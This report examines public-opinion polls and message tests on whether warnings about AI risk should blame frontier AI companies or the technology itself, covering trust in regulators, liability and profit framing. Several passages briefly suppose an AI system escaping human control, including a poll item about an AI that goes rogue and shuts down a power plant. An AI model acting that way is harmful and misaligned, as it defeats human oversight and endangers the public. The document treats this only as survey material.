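# Blaming AI Companies for AI Risk: What Public Message Tests Show

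## What it means to blame the companies rather than the technology

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk is the possibility that AI systems do serious harm, for example by putting people out of work, helping someone build a weapon or escaping human control. The few firms that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are known as frontier AI companies. Anyone warning the public about AI risk chooses, sometimes without noticing, whether to talk about those companies or the technology. Pollsters, academics and campaign groups have tested both kinds of message, mostly in the United States, and organisations with a stake in AI policy paid for much of that work.

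People who blame the companies attribute AI risk to the firms' conduct or motives, while people who blame the technology attribute it to what the systems can do. The size of the danger is a separate matter, since someone who expects AI to cause human extinction can make either argument, and so can someone who worries only about jobs.

### Three ways to blame a company

Some critics call the companies untrustworthy, saying that they mislead the public about their systems, break their promises, and should not be left to check their own work. Others accuse them of putting profit and a rich elite first, so that a few owners collect the gains while everyone else carries the risk. Still others say the companies are racing recklessly, each releasing systems it does not yet understand for fear that a rival will do so first.

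Each variant suggests a different remedy. A company that people distrust can open itself to outside inspection. The charge that companies put profit first suggests a financial remedy, such as taxes or liability (legal responsibility to pay for harm one has caused). If the problem is that companies are racing each other, even honest managers might cut corners because they expect competitors to, and only a rule that binds every firm at once would stop them.

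The profit variant becomes populist when a speaker sets a wealthy few against everyone else. *The Populist Zeitgeist* (2004), by the political scientist Cas Mudde, defines populism more strictly than the everyday sense of crowd-pleasing. It describes an ideology that divides society into two homogeneous and hostile groups, "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite", and holds that politics should express the people's general will. Mudde calls populism "thin-centred" because it has few ideas of its own and combines easily with others, such as socialism or nationalism, which is why it appears on both left and right. He writes that populism has deep roots in mainstream American politics, traditionally more in the Democratic Party, though Republicans have used it too.

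By this standard, a complaint that one firm skimped on safety tests is not populist. The elite that populists attack is very often the political class rather than business, so a listener who responds to populism may distrust the regulator as much as the company. Mudde also notes that populists do not necessarily object to experts. Canada's Social Credit movement wanted the people to set the broad aims and experts to work out the means. Listeners may therefore respond differently to a warning that calls for independent inspectors than to one that calls for action by the federal government.

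### One danger, two messages

Take the danger that a chatbot helps a terrorist make a biological weapon. The following pair is an illustration and comes from no poll.

> AI companies are rushing out chatbots that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, because stopping to make them safe would cost money.

> The newest AI chatbots could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, because they can explain in plain steps what used to take years of training.

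Both messages describe the same danger but give different reasons for it. The company message still depends on the claim that the technology is dangerous, since rushing out a harmless chatbot would alarm nobody. It adds a culprit and two motives, haste and money, so if it did better in a test, the tester could not tell which addition made the difference. The technology message leaves readers to wonder who released the technology.

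Real texts can blame both the technology and the companies. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), an essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, argues that the debate of 2025 set humans against machines, that this framing had limited political pull, and that populism against institutions suits American politics better. This is an opinion, not a finding from a message test. The essay's passage on humans versus machines mixes the two arguments, with people losing out to advances in AI and also to "the companies it is associated with". Elsewhere, the essay describes employers replacing workers with machines and argues that the companies profiting from AI should bear the costs.

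Blame for companies and fear of the technology also appeared together in the argument over nuclear power. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, according to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, "public accountability" and "runaway technology" became the main ways of interpreting the issue. The accident supported both interpretations, and people could accept both. A magazine cover showing the reactor with the words "Nuclear Nightmare" presented the technology as out of control, while reporters went on to find incompetence and faulty management at plants across the country.

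### Why naming a culprit might matter

Scholars of political communication call this kind of selective emphasis framing. *Gun Policy, Opinion, Tragedy, and Blame Attribution* (Haider-Markel and Joslyn, 2001) quotes a standard definition by Robert Entman, in which framing means selecting some aspects of a matter and making them more salient to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. An argument about the technology mostly covers the problem, while one that blames companies adds a cause and a moral judgement and points towards a remedy.

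The main reason to expect that blaming the companies rather than the technology affects policy opinion comes from the political scientist Shanto Iyengar. For *How Citizens Think about National Issues* (1989), he showed people in Suffolk County, New York, videotapes relating to poverty, racial inequality, crime and terrorism, and had them fill in questionnaires before and after. On all four issues, whom people held responsible affected their opinions, whatever their party, political outlook or social status. Iyengar distinguished causal responsibility (who or what produced the problem) from treatment responsibility (who can relieve it). People generally viewed those they held responsible for the cause negatively and those they held responsible for the cure positively.

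Blaming AI companies for a problem is a claim about its cause. People who make that claim usually also want government to fix the problem through a law, a regulator or a court. A listener may well agree that the companies are at fault and still doubt that government can do anything useful about it.

People who hold an actor responsible for a problem tend to favour remedies aimed at that actor, but not always. Mayer and Kohl (2024), in *Playing the blame game*, reviewed earlier work and found that people who place responsibility outside the individual generally support government action more. In their own experiment, 113 people read an article that blamed either manufacturers or consumers for plastic waste. Blaming manufacturers did not significantly raise support for regulating them, though with so few participants the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Blaming consumers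 lowered support for rules on consumers, probably because the readers were consumers themselves and did not like being blamed.

The reason given for layoffs can easily change whom people blame. In *Framing Layoffs*, Brutger and Guisinger (2021) gave almost 6,000 Americans and Canadians a news report about General Motors closing plants. Of those who read a version that gave no reason, 40.8 percent blamed the company's management and 31.9 percent blamed government policy. Others were randomly assigned a version that gave a reason. When the reason was new tariffs on steel and aluminium, the share blaming government rose by 27 points and the share blaming GM fell by 18. Citing foreign competition reduced blame on GM by 7 points, and citing the pandemic reduced it by 12. Policy opinions changed much less. Support for freer trade shifted by 3 to 5 percent in the direction the tariff stories implied,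 and support for unemployment benefits and retraining did not change. Even the trade result is ambiguous, because a story about harmful tariffs could have changed people's views on trade directly rather than by changing whom they blamed.

No version of the report made GM look worse, so the experiment shows how a firm can reduce the blame it gets, but not how a critic can increase it. The result is still a problem for the message that accuses companies of racing. A race is an outside pressure, much like foreign competition, so a company can reply that its rivals leave it no choice. If GM is any guide, some listeners will accept that excuse. Complexity may also help firms. *Ambiguous Actorhood* (Knight and Goldstein, 2026) reports a survey experiment on corporate wrongdoing in which people blamed the core corporate actors less when the organisation was more fragmented, although blame was high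 throughout.

Colonnelli, Gormsen and McQuade (2023), in *Selfish Corporations*, come closer to testing the company-blaming argument. They surveyed 6,727 Americans about government bailouts of large corporations. Half answered questions about corporate conduct (executive pay, taxes, emissions and so on) before giving their view on bailouts, and the other half answered them afterwards. Answering the conduct questions first strongly reduced support for bailouts. Showing people a video about corporate responsibility also lowered support, whether the video was negative or positive. Colonnelli and colleagues suggest that the subject itself calls up bad memories, such as the Enron accounting scandal, regardless of the message's tone. People at every income level already thought big companies did too little for society.

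If that carries over to AI, a message blaming companies only has to remind people of resentment they already feel. It may not, though, because people who trust no one can favour refusing a company a bailout but may not want to regulate one, since that gives somebody else more power.

Whether a message blames one company or the whole industry may also matter. Iyengar called stories about particular cases episodic and stories about the wider background thematic. According to Springer and Harwood's (2023) summary of his experiments on crime, poverty and unemployment, thematic coverage led people to blame society, for instance failed government programmes or economic conditions. In *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, Iyengar (1996) complains that television's reliance on episodic stories leads viewers to hold private actors responsible rather than government. By that logic, a message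 about one reckless chief executive might produce plenty of anger at him but not much demand for a law.

How people respond to messages about blame also depends on their party. Shortly after the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, Haider-Markel and Joslyn telephoned 490 adults in Kansas and asked who or what was most to blame. Some first heard that many people blamed weak gun laws, and the share blaming guns rose from 3.4 to 16.9 percent. Others heard that many people blamed violence in the media, and the share blaming the media rose from 8.8 to 25.9 percent. Haider-Markel and Joslyn conclude that such messages activate what partisans already believe and are unlikely to convert anyone.

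Their evidence for that conclusion is weaker than their evidence for the main shifts. Splitting fewer than 300 people by party leaves small groups, and the media message had about the same estimated effect on Democrats as on Republicans (0.78 and 0.73 in their regressions). The estimate for Democrats was not statistically significant because it was less precise. The gun message appeared about twice as strong among Democrats, but again with wide margins of error.

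Nisbet (2009), in *Communicating Climate Change*, saw a partisan pattern in responses to both blame and catastrophe messages about climate change. Accusing the George W. Bush administration of a "war on science" energized scientists and many Democrats, while other people ignored it or, if Republican, felt further alienated. Warnings of melting ice and flooded cities invited the charge of alarmism. Nisbet was interpreting polls and campaigns rather than reporting an experiment, and the blame fell on a politician rather than a company. Only tests on AI can settle whether blaming an AI company divides the parties in the same way.

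### What a message test can measure

A message test is any study in which researchers show people arguments and measure any of four kinds of response. A message may do well on one and badly on another.

The simplest measure is how many people agree with a statement. In a forced choice, people must pick one of two opposed positions, so the result depends heavily on how attractive the pollster makes the alternative. Ratings of single messages have a different weakness. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people give high ratings so freely that the messages are hard to tell apart.

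Preference means how compelling people find a message compared with other messages. Trippenbach and colleagues measured it with maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff). Two of the four researchers are at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. Each of their 1,063 American respondents saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18, and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. A message can rank first without changing anyone's mind, because the people who choose it may already have agreed with it.

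To measure whether a message changes opinion, researchers randomly assign people to see it or not, so that they can attribute differences in the answers to the message. Ordinary polls lack this comparison, and even the order of their questions can affect the answers. In the bailout study, Colonnelli and colleagues shifted opinion just by reordering their questions. A pollster who asks about corporate greed and then about regulation has, in effect, given everyone in the sample a message that blames companies.

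Action is the hardest response to observe. Colonnelli and colleagues ran a further survey in which people could sign a real petition to Congress, email their senators or donate to the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, and the results matched those for opinion. The Seismic respondents only said which messages would make them most likely to act. Agreement is a poor measure of whether people will act or how high a priority they give an issue. Nisbet cites research showing that the intensity of an opinion predicts whether people contact officials or join groups. In January 2009, just 30 percent of Americans rated climate change a top priority, ranking it last among 20 problems.

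A dial test gives more detailed results than any of these. Members of a focus group, a small moderated discussion, listen to a script and turn a dial to show their approval or disapproval moment by moment. Researchers can see which phrases raised or lowered approval, but only among the few people in the room.

The company-blaming argument raises three separate questions. Does blaming the companies persuade people better than describing the technology, when the danger is the same? Does it work on both the left and the right, or does each side picture a different elite? Does distrust of government weaken it, because people who agree that the companies are at fault see nobody fit to restrain them?

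## Polls on trust in AI companies and in government regulators

Blaming AI companies depends on an audience willing to think badly of them, and calling for a law also depends on that audience accepting someone as the enforcer. Pollsters have mostly measured these attitudes in separate questions, and Americans rate AI companies and their own government about equally poorly. But when pollsters make people choose between the two, respondents usually choose government by two or three to one.

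### Trust in the companies

In July 2023 YouGov polled 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), then a new think tank that favoured a cautious approach to AI. According to Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants*, 82 percent did not trust tech executives to regulate AI. Fifty-six percent supported a federal agency to regulate it and 14 percent did not.

Since 82 percent distrusted the executives and 56 percent supported the agency, at least 26 percent of the sample distrusted the executives without supporting the agency. Only 14 percent opposed the agency, so at least 12 percent of the sample distrusted the executives and had no firm view of the agency. From the start, a sizeable group accepted the premise of the company-blaming argument but not its usual conclusion. The executives question was also easy to answer no to, because it asked whether people would give executives the regulator's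 job. Someone could say no and still be content with what the companies sell.

Gallup got a similar number that year with a different question. Tech Brew's *Americans side-eye AI in new Gallup poll* (2023) reported that four in five adults did not trust businesses to use AI responsibly. "Businesses" includes insurers and supermarkets that buy AI software as well as the firms that build it, so the result is weak evidence of how much people trust frontier AI companies.

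Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) reports that 27 percent of people trust tech companies "a lot or some" to do the right thing in developing AI. Blue Rose tests messages for Democrats, and it made these slides for America Is All In, a climate coalition. The slides don't include the wording of the trust question, so the 27 percent is hard to compare with other results. They do include the wording of a related question, which Blue Rose put to 5,008 people on online panels in January 2026. By 69 percent to 17, people agreed that a handful of private tech firms should not be the only ones deciding how AI is built and used. Trump voters (68 percent) agreed almost as often as Harris voters (72 percent). The wording partly explains the high agreement, because few people would want a small private group to decide anything important alone, and respondents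 had only to agree with the statement.

Quinnipiac University, which has no evident stake in AI policy and samples by dialling random telephone numbers, has twice asked whether the people or organisations leading AI development represent respondents' interests. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March survey of 1,397 adults, 5 percent said they did, 47 percent said they did not, and 46 percent did not know enough to say. Eleven months earlier, Quinnipiac University (2025) had found 5, 37 and 54 percent. The net shift was from not knowing enough to feeling unrepresented, but Quinnipiac did not follow the same people, so the polls cannot show which individuals changed their answers.

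In the 2026 survey, 64 percent of adults who said they knew a great deal about AI felt unrepresented by the people who run it, compared with 29 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. Learning about the industry could make people suspicious of it, or suspicious people could read more about it. Republicans were less decided than Democrats about the people who run AI, but hardly more trusting. Only 35 percent of Republicans felt unrepresented, compared with 54 percent of Democrats, but just 5 percent of Republicans and 4 percent of Democrats felt represented.

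For CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), YouGov asked 2,064 adults in May why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities chose gaining more power for themselves and replacing human workers. Somewhat smaller majorities chose advancing science and medicine and making tasks easier, so many respondents must see both good and bad motives. A 2025 press release from the Seismic Foundation, whose staff worked on the ranking study described earlier, reports that the public thinks large AI labs are "playing God" and doubts that they have its best interests at heart. "Playing God" sounds like the pollster's phrase rather than the respondents'.

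Many people also suspect the companies' motives when they offer to be regulated. In June 2026, the polling firm Verasight ran a self-funded survey of 1,690 adults that asked about the rules AI companies have proposed for their industry. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43 percent thought the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9 percent thought they were mainly designed to protect the public, 15 percent saw both motives equally, and a third could not say. A company that answers its critics by calling for regulation will therefore face a good deal of disbelief, though it may be able to persuade some of the undecided.

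The findings above concern companies in general, but the results differed when Blue Rose asked 4,655 people about firms by name in December 2025. Among respondents, 78 percent viewed Google favourably and 19 percent unfavourably, and Amazon did nearly as well. For OpenAI, 29 percent had a favourable view and 36 percent an unfavourable one, while 35 percent said they had not heard enough to judge. That last figure was 79 percent for Anthropic and 56 percent for Elon Musk's xAI. Of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, xAI had the worst balance of favourable to unfavourable views.

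Blue Rose Research reads this as a sign that Americans like tech companies and have concerns about "AI companies". That contrast depends heavily on the labels, because Google is a frontier AI company but the slides list it under tech. People who like Google are probably thinking of search and maps. Still, the result is a practical problem for anyone writing a message that blames companies. Most listeners have no opinion of Anthropic that a speaker could appeal to, and a message that names Google accuses a company that nearly four in five people like. Saying "AI companies" avoids both problems but doesn't identify a specific company.

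### Trust in government to regulate AI

In March and April 2025, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Of the Americans surveyed, 31 percent trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country. The share was 32 percent in Japan, 33 percent in Hungary, 39 percent in Great Britain and 81 percent in Singapore, the highest. The average was 54 percent. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compendium from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reproduces these figures.

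The same chapter reports a higher figure from the Pew Research Center. In spring 2025, 44 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47 percent did not. That is 13 points above the Ipsos figure from roughly the same season. The word "responsibly" in the Ipsos question may make people think of politicians' motives, and "effectively" in Pew's may make them think of competence, although differences in the samples or the answer scales could also explain the gap. Axios cites a third figure, from a study the accounting firm KPMG published in early 2023, in which 49 percent of Americans had confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI. The drop from 49 to 44 to 31 percent is not good evidence of a collapse in trust, because the three studies asked different questions. It is safer to say that between three and five Americans in ten trust the government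 to regulate AI, depending on how the question is worded.

In a May 2026 CBS News survey, two-thirds of adults thought US government policy certainly or probably would not make sure that AI is used in appropriate ways. Majorities of Democrats and independents held this view, while Republicans were divided.

People may expect officials to fail at regulating AI for different reasons. Some may think officials don't understand the technology, while others may think the companies control the officials. A message about company greed fits the second view and might win support for a regulator that the companies could not influence, but it gives people who hold the first view no reason to expect better rules.

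Many people who doubt the government also want it to do more. In March 2026 Quinnipiac University found that 74 percent of adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 percent a year earlier. It also found that 76 percent thought businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, so at least half of adults must have held both views.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a nonpartisan center at the University of Pennsylvania that surveys a randomly recruited panel, found similar results. In its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 65 percent of 1,330 adults surveyed in February and March said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 percent said it had done too much. In its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68 percent said in June and July that the government had done too little, an increase small enough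 to be due to chance.

Republicans are less likely to give that answer. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58 percent of Republicans said too little, compared with 80 percent of Democrats. Quinnipiac found a wider gap, 59 percent to 88 percent. Both pollsters asked people to judge the record of a government run by Donald Trump's administration, which gave Republicans an obvious reason to be kind. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Republicans are less worried about AI or like the companies more.

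The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a survey from June 2026, supports that reading. One question described the federal government's work with major AI companies to let government experts test the most advanced models before release. Republicans supported the testing by 65 percent to 18 and Democrats by 56 to 28, which reversed the usual party difference on regulation for a programme that people would associate with the Trump administration. The respondents were likely voters, with only a few hundred in each party group, so the exact margins should be treated with some caution.

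People also rate different government bodies very differently. Blue Rose asked who people would trust more to protect communities from the harmful effects of AI data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems. The percentages for the eleven options average about 50, as they would if people had chosen between pairs of options.

| Whom people trust more on data centres | All | Harris voters | Trump voters |
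|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency | 72% | 74% | 69% |
| Your governor | 66% | 71% | 60% |
| Democrats in Congress | 48% | 78% | 18% |
| The Trump administration | 44% | 14% | 74% |
| Republicans in Congress | 43% | 17% | 69% |
| Big Tech companies | 26% | 26% | 27% |

Harris and Trump voters disagreed sharply about politicians but hardly at all about agencies or Big Tech. This suggests that a message calling for an expert inspectorate would win support across parties more easily than one calling for action by Congress or the White House. The evidence is indirect, since a climate group sponsored the survey and the question was about electricity bills and pollution, where the Environmental Protection Agency has decades of history and a reputation that no AI regulator has.

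### Two distrusts in one question

*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* reports the results of two questions that Blue Rose Research put to 2,716 people on online panels on March 10, 2026. Each question asked how far people trusted a statement about AI from "leaders in government and the technology industry."

Six percent of respondents completely trusted the leaders' claim that AI would create "economic productivity that benefits everyone", 30 percent somewhat trusted it, 34 percent somewhat distrusted it and 22 percent completely distrusted it. Net trust, or total trust minus total distrust, was −20 points. For the claim that AI would not cause widespread job losses, the figures were 6, 20, 35 and 32 percent, and net trust was −41 points.

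These numbers can't prove that people distrust AI companies or that they distrust the government, because the question covers both groups but allows only one answer. People who trust their senator but think technology bosses are liars have to say that they distrust the statement, and so do people who admire the bosses but think their senator is a liar. People who see a single elite holding two kinds of office, the populist view that Mudde described, give the same answer. An advocate could therefore wrongly cite the numbers as proof of distrust in AI companies, and an opponent of regulation could wrongly cite them as proof of distrust in the government.

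Some of the distrust may be of the claims rather than the speakers. The same leaders did 21 points worse when they promised no widespread job losses than when they promised shared gains, and only the promise had changed. People seem to have judged the claim partly on whether they already believed it, so even someone who strongly trusted both groups might have thought the claim about jobs was wrong.

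Blue Rose could easily have separated distrust of government from distrust of the technology industry by randomly assigning a third of its 2,716 respondents to a version about leaders in government, a third to a version about leaders in the technology industry, and the rest to the combined version. The difference between the first two scores would have shown which group lowers the claim's score more. The existing items show that a reassuring message from the two groups together is unlikely to work, but they give a critic little evidence about which one to attack.

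People who distrust both groups may dislike them most when they work together. Harbath, in *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, summarised a poll for the Rainey Center, a policy organisation, on multi-billion-dollar federal contracts with technology companies to use AI in fields such as law enforcement and immigration. More voters disapproved than approved of every government use of AI in the poll, and by 54 percent to 15, voters wanted tech chief executives to stay out of politics entirely. Yet 81 percent called it essential or important that presidential candidates in 2028 have a clear plan for regulating AI and protecting jobs. Harbath's summary gives no sample size or dates. If the figures are accurate, many voters who disapprove of the government buying AI from these companies still want it to regulate them.

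### What people choose when they distrust both

Someone can have little confidence in the local food inspector and still not want restaurants to inspect themselves, so a poll that measures only trust in a regulator doesn't show what people would prefer instead. To learn that, a pollster has to ask people to compare the alternatives.

*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) describes an online survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted on June 10 and 11, 2026. Respondents came from opt-in panels, whose members have signed up to take surveys, and the sample was weighted to match the electorate. Asked to choose between safety standards led by the government and standards led by AI companies, 62 percent chose the government, 24 percent chose the companies and 14 percent were unsure. Democrats chose the government by 67 to 23, Republicans by 61 to 25 and independents by 57 to 25.

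The full wording in the toplines explains some of that margin. Respondents were first told that some officials and industry leaders think AI companies understand the technology best and should lead, while others want a stronger role for government because the risks could affect the public and national security. Under the company-led option, firms would write and follow their own standards, "with the companies themselves evaluating whether they are meeting those standards". Under the other, the federal government would set "clear" standards and check compliance. So the company option had firms judging their own work, while the government option implied a competent regulator, with no reminder that officials might be slow, ignorant of the technology or friendly with the industry. The company-led option would probably have done better if it had included an outside auditor.

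The institute is not a neutral party. In AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, about an earlier poll, its director Daniel Colson said that voters supported public safety and "not an industry-led approach". But its 2026 survey also contains questions that give the case against government a fair hearing, and government still came out ahead:

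- On testing for national security risks, the AIPI told people that critics feared too much government influence over private companies and slower American development. Support was 59 percent and opposition 23.
- On a formal safety review before release, it told them that opponents feared red tape and officials with too much control over which products reach the public. Support was 65 percent and opposition 19.

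The testing question drew the lowest support of the eight ways the AIPI asked about federal oversight. Support was highest, at 78 percent to 8, when the alternative was no regulation at all. Both the proposals and the objections varied between questions, so the 19-point range doesn't measure how much a reminder about government reduces support. The results do show that people still supported oversight after such a reminder.

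Verasight, a pollster with less at stake than the AIPI, asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety. Of its respondents, 49 percent chose the government, 16 percent chose the companies, and 35 percent were not sure. The ratio is close to the AIPI's, but many more people were undecided. Verasight then asked whom people trusted more to determine whether a particular model was safe, the US government or the model's maker, Anthropic. The government was the choice of 30 percent and Anthropic of 14 percent, while 56 percent said they did not know enough about the situation. In the same survey, 80 percent supported giving the federal government the power to block a risky system. Far more people wanted the government to have that power than trusted its judgment on this model, though some may have held back only because they had not followed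 the case.

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that seems at first to contradict the findings above. A Democratic and a Republican firm, which run Fox News's surveys jointly, polled 1,001 registered voters on December 12–15, 2025. Asked who should oversee AI, 28 percent chose the tech industry itself, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation.

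The industry came first because Fox split the government option into three. State governments, Congress and the president together drew 61 percent, almost exactly the AIPI's figure for government-led standards, and the industry's 28 percent is close to the AIPI's 24. The sum is not a perfect substitute for a two-way question, because a voter whose first choice is her state might prefer the industry to Congress. Balara's reading that voters were divided over who should oversee AI is fair, since most wanted a public body but disagreed about which one.

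In May 2026 Fox asked a different question, and this time the industry and the federal government scored nearly the same. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported that 54 percent of 1,002 registered voters assigned a great deal of responsibility to the tech industry, 51 percent to the federal government and 39 percent to state governments. People rated each body separately, so the percentages add up to well over 100. At least 5 percent must have assigned a great deal of responsibility to both the industry and the federal government, and the true share is surely much larger.

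The AIPI's voters had to choose one leader for one task, writing and checking safety standards. Fox's voters could assign responsibility to everybody without saying for what. Responsibility can mean authority, as when someone is responsible for a department, or obligation, as when someone is responsible for a mess. A person who blames the companies could say that they bear a great deal of responsibility, meaning that they should fix the problems they cause, and still choose government-led standards in the AIPI's survey without contradiction. Fox's question does not separate responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for curing it, the distinction Iyengar makes in the work described in the previous section. Quoting the 54 percent as support for self-regulation would therefore be a misuse of the figure. The same Fox voters favoured protecting the public interest over promoting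 innovation by 80 percent to 19, and 77 percent thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to deal with AI regulation.

A 2025 Gallup survey had a similar design and result. Asked who should create the rules for private companies developing AI, 54 percent said the US government and 53 percent said the companies together. Respondents could again choose both. Only 16 percent would let each company write its own rules. People seem far more comfortable with common rules for the industry than with each company setting its own, which is roughly what one would expect if they worried about a race.

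| Poll | What people had to do | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Choose who leads on safety standards | 62% | 24% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Choose who has the final say in a dispute | 49% | 16% |
| Balara, December 2025 | Choose one overseer | 61% across Congress, states and president | 28% |
| Balara, May 2026 | Rate each body's responsibility | 51% federal, 39% state | 54% |
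| Gallup, 2025 | Say who should create rules, with more than one answer possible | 54% | 53% jointly, 16% each for itself |

Polls disagree about how many people would rather have the states lead on AI regulation than the federal government. When Annenberg asked in early 2026 which should take the lead, 52 percent said the federal government, 15 percent said the states and a third were unsure. In Fox's December poll, the states came out slightly ahead of Congress. While Washington was debating preemption, a federal law that would bar states from making their own AI rules, AIPI asked voters about it. Only 16 percent would have barred the states, 20 percent would have let them set their own rules, and 50 percent would have let them regulate until Congress passed a law. Most people appear to want somebody to act now and would accept a federal law once one passes.

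Independent experts get more support than either government or companies. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 72 percent said independent experts should conduct safety tests. In Verasight's survey, 89 percent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, nine points more than supported letting the federal government block a risky one. Neither pollster asked who would appoint or pay the experts. People who distrust both companies and the government might be less supportive if they learned that one of the two would have to do so.

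### Liability and other remedies that lean less on a regulator

Liability is another remedy that should appeal to people who blame the companies and doubt the government, because an injured person can sue the company without anyone having to set up a new agency or trust its staff.

The fullest test comes from the Institute for Family Studies (IFS), a right-leaning think tank that has campaigned against preemption. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with a national sample and larger samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. Nationally, about 80 percent wanted Congress to hold AI companies legally liable for harms to children, with strong support among voters in both parties.

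Harm to children is the easiest case there is. Toscano and Stone therefore also described five things an AI system might do and asked whether the company should face major financial fines or penalties. The share who said yes was:

- 70 percent if it convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide
- 70 percent if it gave instructions to a terrorist
- 69 percent if it went rogue and shut down a power plant
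- 58 percent if it caused a major error in a legal case
- 43 percent if it gave a student incorrect study help

Support falls as the harm gets smaller, which suggests that people were weighing the cases and not simply favoring punishment for AI companies every time they were asked.

The power plant item combines the two arguments. Its danger, a system that escapes human control, is the stock example of the technology argument, while its remedy belongs to the company-blaming argument. Hardly any more voters excused the company in this case than in the cases of the teenager or the terrorist, although it could say that nobody told the system to do it. One might have expected some voters to accept that defence, as some of Brutger and Guisinger's readers accepted that tariffs explained General Motors' layoffs. For these voters, a warning about rogue AI is compatible with a demand that companies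 pay for what their systems do.

The question's wording limits what the figure shows. It specified the company as the one to be penalised, with no option to blame the plant's operator, a hacker or a negligent regulator. It also left out possible downsides, such as higher prices or companies withdrawing useful products. Support was mostly slightly higher in the six states than nationwide, particularly in the cases of the suicide and the public catastrophes, which is notable because five of the states are Republican and one is a swing state.

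In one forced choice in the AIPI's June survey, only 8 percent of voters wanted to hold users of AI models responsible for all illegal activity and add no rules for producers, while 78 percent preferred to make companies build in safeguards against bioweapons and loss of human control. When the alternative was a temporary ban on more powerful systems, the share choosing to leave responsibility with users rose to 17 percent. The AIPI also found that 82 percent agreed companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, and 84 percent agreed Congress should address the risk of losing control. These levels are probably inflated, because people readily agree with such statements when nobody presents the other side, but support was nearly equal for giving the duty to companies and to Congress.

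Other sponsors have found majorities for liability in less dramatic cases. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the progressive advocacy group, found that 59 percent thought people harmed by misleading, illegal or otherwise faulty AI recommendations should be able to hold developers or deployers liable. Deployers are the businesses that put an AI system to use, so this question extends liability to more companies than the IFS ones. The result is close to the 58 percent who would penalise a company for a botched legal case. A survey by Anthropic, which would itself be subject to such liability, also found that liability for harm was among the areas where Americans most wanted government action, at 49 percent, behind privacy at 56 and child safety at 52.

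Yet liability also depends on government. The 80 percent in Toscano and Stone's survey wanted Congress to impose it, and a public authority has to levy any fine. Courts are part of the state too, although people may trust a jury where they would not trust an agency. None of these surveys asked about that. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, also depends on government, since it would protect the right of AI companies' employees to report safety problems to the government. When the AIPI asked about the bill in June, voters supported it by 69 percent to 14, including 70 percent of Republicans and 68 percent of Democrats.

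Lawsuits also come after the harm, and voters seem to want someone to check beforehand. In an AIPI poll, 68 percent chose a formal review before release, while 20 percent chose a light-touch approach in which companies would mostly test their own models and the government would step in mainly after problems occurred. Republicans preferred the review by 64 to 24 percent. Because the light-touch option combined self-testing with late intervention, people may have been rejecting the self-testing rather than the late intervention. Still, the poll provides no evidence that voters who are angry at the companies would settle for suing them afterwards.

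## Forced-choice polls that set profit or speed against the public

Someone can want the government to regulate AI companies without thinking that the companies have done anything wrong. A pollster has to mention profit in the question to find out how people respond to the charge that the companies put profit first. Blue Rose Research, which tests messages for Democrats, ran such a poll on March 11, 2026, asking 6,594 people on online panels to choose between the interests of tech companies and those of workers who lose their jobs to AI.

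### Workers or profits

Blue Rose Research asked which should be the higher priority for the government as AI grows. One option was to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, by funding new jobs and basic benefits such as health care, "even if that means limiting the amount that American tech companies can profit". The other was to give American tech companies incentives to keep innovating so that the country outcompetes the rest of the world, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs in the US". Respondents chose helping workers by 58 percent to 20, with 22 percent unsure.

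On the other, blunter question, 55 percent of people said that tech companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should be financially responsible for the American jobs it eliminates, while 24 percent said that the companies should profit as much as the free market allows.

The firm had asked 6,265 people more general questions about corporations and the rich in December 2025. The table shows those results beside the results of the AI questions from March, with the gap between Kamala Harris voters and Donald Trump voters in 2024.

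| Position chosen | All | Harris voters | Trump voters | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| America is rigged for the elite (not mostly fair) | 64% | 88% | 41% | 47 |
| Government should control big corporations' unfair prices (not leave them to the market) | 56% | 68% | 44% | 24 |
| Tech companies should pay for jobs AI eliminates (not profit freely) | 55% | 64% | 46% | 18 |
| Help for displaced workers (not incentives for tech companies) | 58% | 67% | 50% | 17 |
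| Fund a worker programme by taxing the companies that profit most from AI | 49% | 47% | 50% | −3 |
| Fund it by taxing fortunes above $50 million | 27% | 33% | 20% | 13 |

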